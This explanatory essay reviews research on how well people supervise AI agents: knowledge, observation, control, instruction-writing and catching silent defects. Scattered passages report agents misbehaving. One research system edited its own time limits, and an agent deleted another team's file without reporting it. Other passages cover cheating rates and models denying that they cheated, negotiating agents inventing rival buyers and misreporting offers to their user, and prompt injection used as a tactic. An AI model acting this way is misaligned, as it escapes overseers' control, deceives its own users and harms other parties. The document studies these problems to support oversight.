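# Differences in people's ability to supervise AI agents, and how to support it

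## What supervising an AI agent requires

An AI agent is an AI system that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as files, a browser, a command line or a payment account. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer, but an agent can send the email, delete the file or pay the invoice itself. Most agents combine a large language model, which turns a goal stated in ordinary language into a plan, with software that carries it out. OpenAI announced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, and agents began to enter everyday work during 2026.

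Supervision, also called oversight, means instructing the agent, following what it does, checking its work, and stopping or correcting it. The supervisor is usually the person who wanted the task done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents that ask for approval as they work blur the distinction between user and overseer, so one person has to pursue a goal and oversee its pursuit at the same time. People who let an agent handle their inbox normally have neither the licence nor the many hours of training that a pilot has for monitoring an autopilot.

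A person uses an AI agent responsibly when they take reasonable care to prevent harm to themselves and others and do not set out to cause it. Someone can meet this standard and still miss a fault. How much care is reasonable depends on what the person could have known and done, which depends on what supervising the agent involves.

### From instruction to result

Suppose the owner of a small firm comes back from two weeks' leave to 600 unread messages. She tells her agent to clear the inbox by archiving what she doesn't need, answering the simple messages and putting any meetings in the calendar. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, identifies four points between a goal and its result at which a person can step in.

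She can set limits before she delegates anything. She might let the agent write drafts but not send them, keep it out of the firm's bank account, and tell it to leave everything from the tax office alone. The model then interprets her request and makes a plan. It may turn "what she doesn't need" into a rule such as "newsletters, and anything older than ten days", which she can remove if the product shows her the plan.

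Then the agent starts opening, archiving and replying to emails. She can follow the list of actions, press stop, or answer permission prompts, which are requests to approve a particular action before the agent takes it. People who see a great many of these prompts tend to stop reading them. The agent may also change its plan along the way, for instance by picking a new time when two meetings clash. At the end she gets a short summary, which she can check against the archive and the sent folder.

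Mistakes are generally harder to correct the later they are caught. Fixing the ten-day rule takes a few seconds in the plan, but undoing its effects in the archive takes perhaps an hour, and no one can take back a reply that a customer has already read. Passi and Singh trace the problem to the owner delegating both the actions and the judgement about which actions the goal calls for. The agent can go wrong in turning the goal into a plan and, separately, in carrying out the plan.

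### Four requirements

Passi and Singh name four requirements for effective supervision. The first is knowledge, an adequate understanding of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls are for. The second is observation, which means being able to see and interpret the agent's actions, including the intermediate steps and assumptions behind the result. The third is control, the power to direct the work, for example by limiting the agent's tools and data or by forbidding certain actions. The fourth is timely intervention, which means pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down the agent before errors compound. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

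Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows what happens when a supervisor lacks knowledge. One task was to label video frames of a walking fruit fly by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. An agent doing this may pass data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one frame, but the code runs without an error and the plot looks plausible. A supervisor with access to the plot, the authority to stop the run and plenty of time would still approve the result unless they knew to look for the shift.

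Experts can also miss an error they know enough to recognize if they look only at the agent's output. In another task, the agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. The final values fell within the team's tolerance, so the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. When they went through its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average.

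A complete log is also not enough for a supervisor to observe what agents do. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and an auditor would have had to read 7,230 words.

A limit gives a supervisor very little control if the agent can rewrite it. Sakana AI built a system called The AI Scientist to automate research, and its team put time limits on the experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The team understood the problem and could see it happening, but they had little control because the system could change the limit.

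Even with the other three in place, a supervisor can intervene too late. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. In a real company, a supervisor who read the log the next morning might understand what had happened and have the power to revoke the agent's access, but the other team would still be without its file.

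Controls that a person sets in advance can replace some observation. For example, an agent without permission to send mail will not send a bad reply, even if nobody is watching. But the person still needs knowledge to set these controls, because they only cover failures the person thought of beforehand.

The framework comes largely from close study of one laboratory, where the team mostly examined runs after they had ended. It shows how supervision breaks down, but not how often. Passi and Singh also report that the products they observed mostly offer ways to intervene, with less help for knowing and observing, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of what the agent did. They conclude that the companies that build agents and those who deploy them should carry more of the burden.

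### Ability, willingness and circumstances

Whether a supervisor meets the four requirements depends on their ability, their willingness and their circumstances, meaning the time, authority and tools they have. Shortfalls in these are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same harm.

Suppose a firm's AI agent drafts a reply accepting a supplier's new contract terms, under which the firm pays for goods damaged in transit. Somebody approves the permission prompt, and the firm later loses £40,000.

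- The person at the screen may be a trainee who read the draft twice and didn't understand what the clause meant. The trainee lacked the ability.
- It may be a sales manager who would have spotted the clause in seconds, but approved the draft unread in order to get home. Here willingness was missing.
- Or it may be a contractor who knew about such clauses and wanted to check, but whose employer allowed twenty seconds per draft and gave no right to hold one back. The circumstances ruled out proper supervision.

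The record would show the same prompt, approval and sent message in all these cases, so an investigator could not tell from it which person had been at the screen. Yet the remedies have little in common. A course in contract terms would help the trainee but not the contractor. Blame also differs, because the manager fell short of responsible use, while the contractor may have taken all the care that the job permitted. Passi and Singh use the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people like the contractor, who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. The trainee is the hardest to judge, because it matters whether they could have realised that they lacked the knowledge the task required.

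It is often hard to tell whether poor supervision comes from a lack of ability or a lack of will. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These developers presumably had the skill to look further. Perhaps they didn't care to, or perhaps the agent produced more than anyone could read, which Mitchell and colleagues say is common. A catch rate, the share of harmful actions or faulty results that a person or an automatic check stops, isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Deliberate misuse is a separate problem of will, in which the person intends the harm and greater ability makes things worse.

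### Longer tasks and uneven agents

How much a supervisor has to catch also depends on the agent, and agents are changing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

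A 27-hour task represents more than three working days of human labour. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work (a guess, and an optimistic one for some work), a one-hour task needs six minutes of review and a 27-hour task needs almost three hours. Half the attempts at 27-hour tasks also fail.

The exact number is somewhat uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between the people METR tested, would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At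 a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

AI agents lag on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. So the fastest gains have come on tasks where software can check the answer. A person has to check the rest, and each piece of work they check may be getting longer.

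Agents also differ greatly in how often they cheat, either by taking a shortcut that makes an unfinished task look finished or by crossing a boundary to finish it. Researchers call this reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparisons in early December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

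Over 500 runs, those rates would mean about 4 cheats from GPT-6.2 Astra and 314 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A supervisor using Gemini would have to catch almost 99% of its cheats to let through as few as a supervisor using GPT who caught none. The rates come from Gray Swan scenarios and will probably differ for tasks at home or in the office, such as managing an inbox. Still, the choice of model, which an employer often makes, can matter more than a large difference in skill between two people. The rates can also change with what an agent sees. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents that rarely cheat alone mostly cheat once they have seen a teammate's cheat.

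Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Ordinary users also run into less dramatic trouble. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. About 17% involved destructive actions. Nearly 80% did negligible or minor damage, and 3.4% did severe damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and they include only faults that somebody noticed.

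Better agents can make supervision easier, but they may also leave supervisors less prepared to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues recount it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared when the system most needs help. Operators used to get their practice from the routine cases that the machine now handles. A business owner who has answered her own mail for ten years knows which customer takes offence easily and which supplier slips new terms into a friendly note. After a year of delegating her mail she knows less of this, and a new employee who has only ever approved drafts may never learn it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the evidence that this applies to AI agents as still emerging, and some of what they cite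 concerns essay writing and chatbots. But if Bainbridge was right, the supervisor of an agent that cheats only once in 125 runs has much less cheating to catch but also gets much less practice at catching it.

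## Giving an agent instructions that match one's aims

Supervision starts before the agent acts, when the person tells it what they want. The model behind the agent generates each action from text: the product's standing instructions, the user's request, and any files and messages the agent has opened. If the request leaves something open, the model fills it in with whatever its training makes likely, and often nothing on the screen shows this.

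Suppose a woman tells her agent to sell her car for the best price it can get. Her request doesn't say how long she can wait, the lowest price she would accept, whether the agent should mention the worn clutch, or whether it may invent a rival buyer. A friend selling the car for her would know some of the answers and call her about the others, but the agent may go ahead without asking. Clearer writing would fix the omissions she made because the answers seemed obvious, but it wouldn't help with questions she has never considered.

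Some people already write more for an AI than they would for a colleague. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people write specifications for long tasks, includes a brief for an AI that repeats everything in the brief for a human teammate, then tells the AI to check in at least once a day with what it has learned, where it is stuck and what it will do next. Presumably a human teammate would have done that without being told.

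Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, compare an instruction to an employment contract. No employer can write a contract that covers every situation, so employers rely on pay, pride and reputation to keep people working toward the right goal in the cases it leaves out. An AI agent has no wage to lose, and its behaviour in those cases depends on its training. Users can't inspect that training and can learn about it only by trying the agent out. The agent may therefore follow an incomplete instruction toward something its user didn't want, a risk Imas and colleagues call "specification hazard".

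### A negotiation in which only the instructions differed

Imas and colleagues asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota, to find out how much the instructions matter. According to *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers, 299 people wrote instructions and 304 bargained directly with each other for comparison. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. At a price of $20,500, for example, the seller gained $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. If they reached no agreement, neither gained anything.

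Each author wrote one playbook for a buying agent and one for a selling agent, and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting the playbooks. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds. Authors earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 their agents gained on average. Everyone had the same goal, the same facts about the car and the same model, so differences in authors' results had to come from their instructions or from chance, since a language model can respond differently to the same text.

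The results varied widely, with one cluster at zero and another at an even split. According to *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, 73% of the variation depended on who had written the instructions. The characteristics that the researchers measured, including demographics, personality and negotiating experience, explained about 17%, and the text of the prompts explained 63%. These figures can't be added together because they overlap: the person writing the instructions can affect the agent only through the text.

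*Agentic Interactions* (2026) introduces the term machine fluency for the ability to instruct an agent so that it acts in line with one's own aims. The study found that this ability varies considerably and that people's characteristics partly predict it. Machine fluency accounts for only part of the 83% of variation that the measured characteristics left unexplained, although eLLMo attributes all of it to machine fluency. About 27 of those percentage points were unrelated to who wrote the instructions, and the other 56 must also include effort, knowledge of bargaining and luck in finding a good phrase.

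Each person's agents used the same playbook in one negotiation after another, so the 73% figure shows how much a given playbook matters. It is weaker evidence of whether the same person would write a good one next week or for a different task. eLLMo reports that participants instructed their buying agents more effectively than their selling agents, which suggests that the skill depends partly on the task.

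Skill at bargaining did not carry over directly into skill at instructing an agent to bargain. eLLMo reports that women did worse than men as sellers when people negotiated for themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's. The agents had no information about their authors' gender, so the reversal must have come from the instructions people wrote. An employer who picks the best negotiator in the office to instruct the negotiating agent could be picking the wrong person.

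Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions before they started. As Bronevetsky describes the difference, bad prompts set strict boundaries such as a minimum and maximum price, while good ones describe the overall goal and a strategy for reaching it. This fits the idea of an incomplete contract. A price floor helps with one situation, but an agent that has a goal and a strategy has something to go on when the other side does something its author hadn't foreseen. (For limits on what an agent may touch, such as a bank account, a strict boundary is still the safer choice.)

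It is less certain that delegation makes outcomes more unequal. eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher with agents than in the human negotiations. Imas and colleagues more cautiously describe the variation among humans as "similar, if not smaller". It is safer to conclude that giving everyone the same agent didn't make outcomes more equal.

### What skilled users do

A negotiating prompt is written once, while much other work with AI is a conversation. Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI assistant. They estimated two scores for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with AI, while taking the difficulty of each problem into account. In simplified form, with $p$ as the probability that a person solves a problem:

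$$\text{alone: } \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - d \qquad\qquad \text{with AI: } \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \kappa - d$$

Here $\theta$ is a person's ability alone, $\kappa$ is their ability with AI, and $d$ is the problem's difficulty. In an invented example, Ana and Ben try a problem with a difficulty of 0. Ana has a $\theta$ of 0 and a $\kappa$ of 1.4, so she has a 50% chance of solving it alone and an 80% chance with AI. Ben has a $\theta$ of 1 and a $\kappa$ of 1.2, so his chances are 73% and 77%. Ben is therefore better than Ana alone but worse with AI. If the two abilities were the same, such reversals would appear only by chance, but Riedl and Weidmann found that the two abilities are separable in the data.

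On average, help from OpenAI's GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and help from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. People who did poorly alone gained the most, though those who did well alone still did best overall.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows, believes or wants, predicted success with AI. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the assistant but no better alone. When the same person's perspective-taking rose or fell from one moment to the next, the quality of the AI's responses changed too. This makes sense if the main problem is what people leave unsaid, because to notice that a request lacks a fact, the writer has to imagine reading it without knowing that fact.

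Both models date from 2024, and neither was tested as an agent. Newer models may infer more of what a user leaves out, which would make perspective-taking less important, or they may take on longer tasks in which an omission does more damage. Later research partly supports these results. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) analysed a large collection of real chat logs and reproduced an Anthropic finding that fluent users mostly treat AI as a thought partner and seldom delegate the whole job. This finding describes how fluent users behave, but it doesn't show whether the perspective-taking result holds for current models.

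Weidmann also worked with Yixian Xu and David Deming on an experiment about leading teams, which NBER's *Leadership Skills* (2025) summarises. Each leader led six randomly assigned human teams, as well as teams of AI agents. The task was a "hidden profile" problem, in which each team member holds a different part of the information. If a team has to choose an office, for instance, one member might know about the rent, another about the damp and a third that the nearby train line will close next year. The leader has to gather all this information from the team within the time limit and then decide.

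Leaders who did well with AI agents also tended to do well with people. The correlation was 0.81, and it was still 0.69 after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence and skill at the task. Teams whose leader was one standard deviation better than average performed about 0.65 standard deviations better than teams with an average leader. Successful leaders asked more questions, took more turns in the conversation and said "we" and "us" more often. Gender, ethnicity and education did not predict success in leading either AI agents or people.

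This suggests that managing AI agents draws on an ordinary human skill, and that job titles and degrees don't show who has it. That doesn't quite fit with the car negotiation, where gender did predict results. The tasks may explain the difference, since a leader can recover from a bad opening by asking another question, while someone writing a playbook has to get it right in advance. The AI teammates were also there to share information in a conversation, so leading them well differs from supervising an agent that spends six hours changing files.

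Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, used newer models to test whether it helps for the user to stay in the conversation. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, using another AI model to play the user. In the baseline condition, the agent got a complete written description of the user's preferences and then worked alone. In the other conditions, it had to find out what the user wanted by talking to them.

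The agent's payout was 13.7% higher on average with an involved user than with the written description. When the user took part only in the opening consultation, the gain was 7.0%, so about half of the benefit came from that conversation and the rest from later guidance. There was no gain when the user answered every query with something like "I'll leave it to you". The gains were large when the parties were simply dividing money, but not significant in two games where they had to find trades that suited both sides. One of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 5, gained hardly anything. The users were simulated, and real people are less patient and less consistent, so the figures for them could be quite different.

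### When the agent mattered more than the instruction

An experiment with real belongings seems to support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an office marketplace in December 2025 where AI agents bought and sold things for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. The answers went into the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. Nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods.

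One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had inferred his taste very accurately from a short interview, but apparently nobody had told it that he had that snowboard.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Only one run counted for the real exchange, and every agent in it used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

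Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less than friendly ones.

Anthropic acknowledges that this is somewhat in tension with the findings of Imas and colleagues. The interview may explain part of the difference. Claude asked everyone about the same things, so people who would have forgotten to name a lowest price were asked for one, whereas in the car negotiation, remembering such details depends partly on machine fluency. Anthropic also compared bargaining styles, and a friendly instruction can be as complete as an aggressive one. The sample was also small. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more per item, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way,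 so the true effect could be a saving as large as the one from having Opus.

The two studies also disagree about how much a better model matters. Imas and colleagues found that it made little difference, perhaps because neither side gains an advantage when both have a stronger model. In Project Deal, some people had a weaker agent than their trading partner, which is probably closer to real markets, where one side may pay for a better agent.

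People with the weaker agent mostly didn't realise that it had cost them money. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance. Some of the 11 may have had good reason for their choice, such as getting a lamp they liked, whatever it cost. But these people could compare four sets of results, whereas a customer whose agent sells a bike for $38 normally sees only that one price.

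A poor result is therefore weak evidence that the instruction was poor, because the agent may have been unable to carry out a good one.

### Better results for the user, and the effect on others

These studies all measure success by what the user or team achieved, whether money gained, problems solved or a correct group decision. Responsible use also requires reasonable care for other people, and someone who scores well on these measures does not necessarily take that care. In the car negotiation, the seller's and buyer's gains always add up to $4,000 if they make a deal. A person whose agent takes $3,500 of that total looks more fluent than one whose agent takes $2,000, but the extra $1,500 comes from the other party.

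eLLMo reports that about 35% of the human pairs split the money evenly, compared with about 14% of the agent pairs. It interprets the difference as a social norm weakening when people delegate. People who bargain directly may settle for half because taking more would feel greedy, even though nobody has told them to be fair. Someone who would do the same may not think to ask for an even split when writing an agent's instructions. But some people may have split evenly just because it was the easiest way to agree, so the lower rate among agent pairs doesn't prove that people who delegated had stopped caring about fairness.

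Agents sometimes negotiate better when they are considerate to the other side. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts people had written for a competition, and found that warmth matters for performance even when both negotiators are machines, as do planning and dominance. MIT Sloan's account of the competition also lists prompt injection among the tactics that can be highly effective. This means planting text that gets the other side's agent to follow one's own instructions. Ranking agents only by results would therefore not distinguish those that succeed through warmth from those that succeed through prompt injection.

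Pan and colleagues measured agents' conduct separately from payout and found the two unrelated. Agents' misconduct toward the other side roughly doubled when a user was present. It included inaccurate claims about the state of the negotiation and made-up pressure, such as a threat to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. In 14.3% of games, agents also misled or pressured their own user, for example by reporting a $48 offer as $52.

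The misconduct does not require a dishonest instruction. It persisted even when the user sent only neutral, prewritten messages. The woman selling her car may never have wanted her agent to invent a rival buyer, and she couldn't tell from a good price that it had.

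## Noticing faults in an agent's work

A supervisor can see some faults at once because a program crashes or a test fails. A silent defect is a fault that triggers no error message or failed test, such as the shifted labels in the fruit fly laboratory.

To fix a fault in an agent's work, a person first has to suspect that something might be wrong, choose a check that could reveal it and read the result correctly. Running twenty tests doesn't help if none of them touches the fault, or if the person misreads the result of the one that does.

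### A billing program that ignores refunds

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed 36 people through these steps as they worked with a coding agent. One task was a short program to calculate each member's total bill. It was supposed to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them too. If a member paid $40 and was later refunded in full, the program still showed a total of $40.

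The code ran and passed the "pre-merge checks", the automatic tests required before participants could hand in their work, so nothing on the screen suggested a problem. To notice one, a participant had to read the task description and wonder whether the program handled each kind of payment properly.

The next step was to find a check that could expose the fault. A test with an approved charge and an equal refund would work, because the total should be zero. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible, but the program would have passed because it handled cancellations correctly. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal the fault either.

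The participant then had to notice that the total wasn't zero, understand why, correct the rule for refunds, and run the test again. Someone who knew Python well might have skipped the tests and found the mistake by reading the code.

All 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, knew at least basic Python. Each did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect, and one with a visible fault that made the checks fail and was explained in a comment. The order varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee a correct program.

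Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%.

### Where the checking broke down

Most participants did check. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the compulsory tests, such as running an example or asking the agent a question. The 43 defects that got through did so at different points:

| What happened | Defects missed |
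|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check aimed at a different risk | 5 |
| A check that exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

More than half of the misses happened when participants relied on general checks. One participant ran the supplied tests, saw them pass and assumed the solution was correct. Another mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. A third had the agent write tests and then ran them. This can work, but if the agent has misunderstood a requirement, such as the rule for refunds, its tests may contain the same mistake. A participant who did better noticed that the program was supposed to treat capital and small letters alike, but the supplied example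 didn't mix them. This participant tried an input that did, and found that the program failed.

People also find it hard to judge checks that an AI has written. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. One AI-written assertion was for a program that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. It compared only numbers with different values, when it should have compared numbers in different positions. If the only close pair in the list is two 5s, the assertion skips that pair and raises an error when the program correctly answers yes.

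Each programmer judged ten assertions, some correct and some incorrect. They accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have got by guessing. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases.

Those rates would make approval a weak filter. Suppose an AI writes 100 assertions and 10 of them are wrong. Programmers who judged as accurately as those in the experiment would accept about 67 of the 90 correct ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, compared with 10% before review, and the programmers would have rejected 23 correct ones.

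Kaufman and Murali found that explanations in plain English didn't improve programmers' judgement overall. Poor explanations, which left out a condition or added one that wasn't there, made programmers less accurate than exact ones did, and more confident than no explanation did (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). An agent's summary of its own work could well have the same effect, though the study tested only short comments on single lines of code.

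### Skill, practice and a recent failure

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who rated themselves more proficient caught more silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But only 6 participants were beginners and 7 were advanced. Each person had two silent defects to catch, so the beginners caught 2 of 12 and the advanced group 8 of 14. One more catch would have raised the beginners' rate to 25%. The direction of the difference is believable, but its size is very uncertain.

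People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably more thorough or successful than people who seldom did. This suggests that knowing the subject, in this case programming, matters more for noticing faults than experience with agents does. But the study had 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit of such experience.

Whether people caught a fault depended at least as much on the fault as on the person. Participants caught the billing fault in 75% of attempts, more than any other. They did worst with a timetable program that was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room but also merged classes that ran back to back. Only 1 of 12 people caught this fault. Exposing it took a test in which one class ended at the exact minute the next began, which few people thought to try. A person's catch rate therefore means little without a description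 of the faults they had to catch.

The catch rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions between the rounds, so many of them learned that a program could pass the checks and still be wrong. The share who did something beyond the compulsory tests stayed at about nine in ten. The clearest improvement was in recognising faults that their checks had exposed, which participants did in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

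One participant said the first results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". People seldom get such feedback within an hour at work, so the first-round figure may be closer to how well they would do there. Part of the improvement may also have come from participants getting used to the tasks.

A visible failure may also make people suspicious, though perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after the task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. If that difference is real, a single success was enough for people to relax again. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right, because the second figure comes from only six people and some tasks differed between the two groups. Overall, participants caught about four in ten silent defects, whether the defects came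 before or after the visible failure.

These catch rates reflect willingness as well as ability. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so not worth much effort. In interviews with 12 other people before the experiment, one admitted to accepting work without reading it and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a problem of awareness. Another said they might not notice they were doing it when they were really busy.

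### Confidence after missing a fault

Calibration is the match between how confident people are in their judgements and how often those judgements are right. If a well-calibrated person is 80% sure that each of ten programs is correct, about eight will be. Good calibration would be very useful to a supervisor, who could spend the most time on the work they felt least sure about.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each task. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed a silent defect. People who caught the defect were hardly more confident than people who missed it, averaging 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second. An employer would therefore have learned very little by asking them whether they were sure. On the timetable task, where 11 of 12 people handed in a faulty program, confidence averaged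 4.08.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful. Sixteen participants caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But the ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than people who gave themselves lower ratings.

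Participants also spent longer on the defects they caught (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes). Neither result proves that more care would have helped them catch the rest, because people who find a fault have to spend time fixing it and may feel afterwards that they were thorough.

Similar overconfidence occurs outside programming. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. Their confidence in individual answers averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, so confidence was little help in deciding which answers to recheck. More than half described relying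 heavily on the AI, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

Fernandes and colleagues then ran a second study, which offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment and included a group without AI. The results were:

| Group | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The AI improved scores, but both groups overestimated themselves by about the same amount. The title of Aalto University's news article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore stronger than the second study supports. The overestimation still matters for supervision, because people with the AI believed they had solved almost four more problems than they had.

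The first study also found that people who rated their technical knowledge of AI higher judged their own performance less accurately. This is weak evidence that learning about AI makes people worse at judging their performance. The correlation between rated knowledge and overestimating one's score was only 0.21, and people who think highly of their technical knowledge may simply think highly of their answers too. Participants' knowledge ratings were almost unrelated to how many problems they solved.

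### Rating one's own skill with AI

A firm that asks employees whether they can supervise an agent learns only how skilled they believe they are. Most measures of AI literacy, which is knowledge of what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to use them sensibly, have the same limit because they are questionnaires in which people rate themselves. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, of which only 3 tested performance.

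Those beliefs predict test results poorly. In *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 288 Taiwanese teachers rated themselves and took a multiple-choice test covering the same broad areas. In the self-rating, they reported, for instance, whether they were skilled at using AI for daily tasks. In the test, they read descriptions of classroom situations and chose what to do. Correlations between the parts of the self-rating and the parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

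Some teachers overrated their ability and others underrated it. Zhang and colleagues grouped the teachers by how their self-ratings compared with their test scores. In one group, 43 teachers rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, while in another, 59 rated themselves low and scored about average. A school that picked its most confident teachers to supervise an agent would include many from the first group and pass over capable people in the second.

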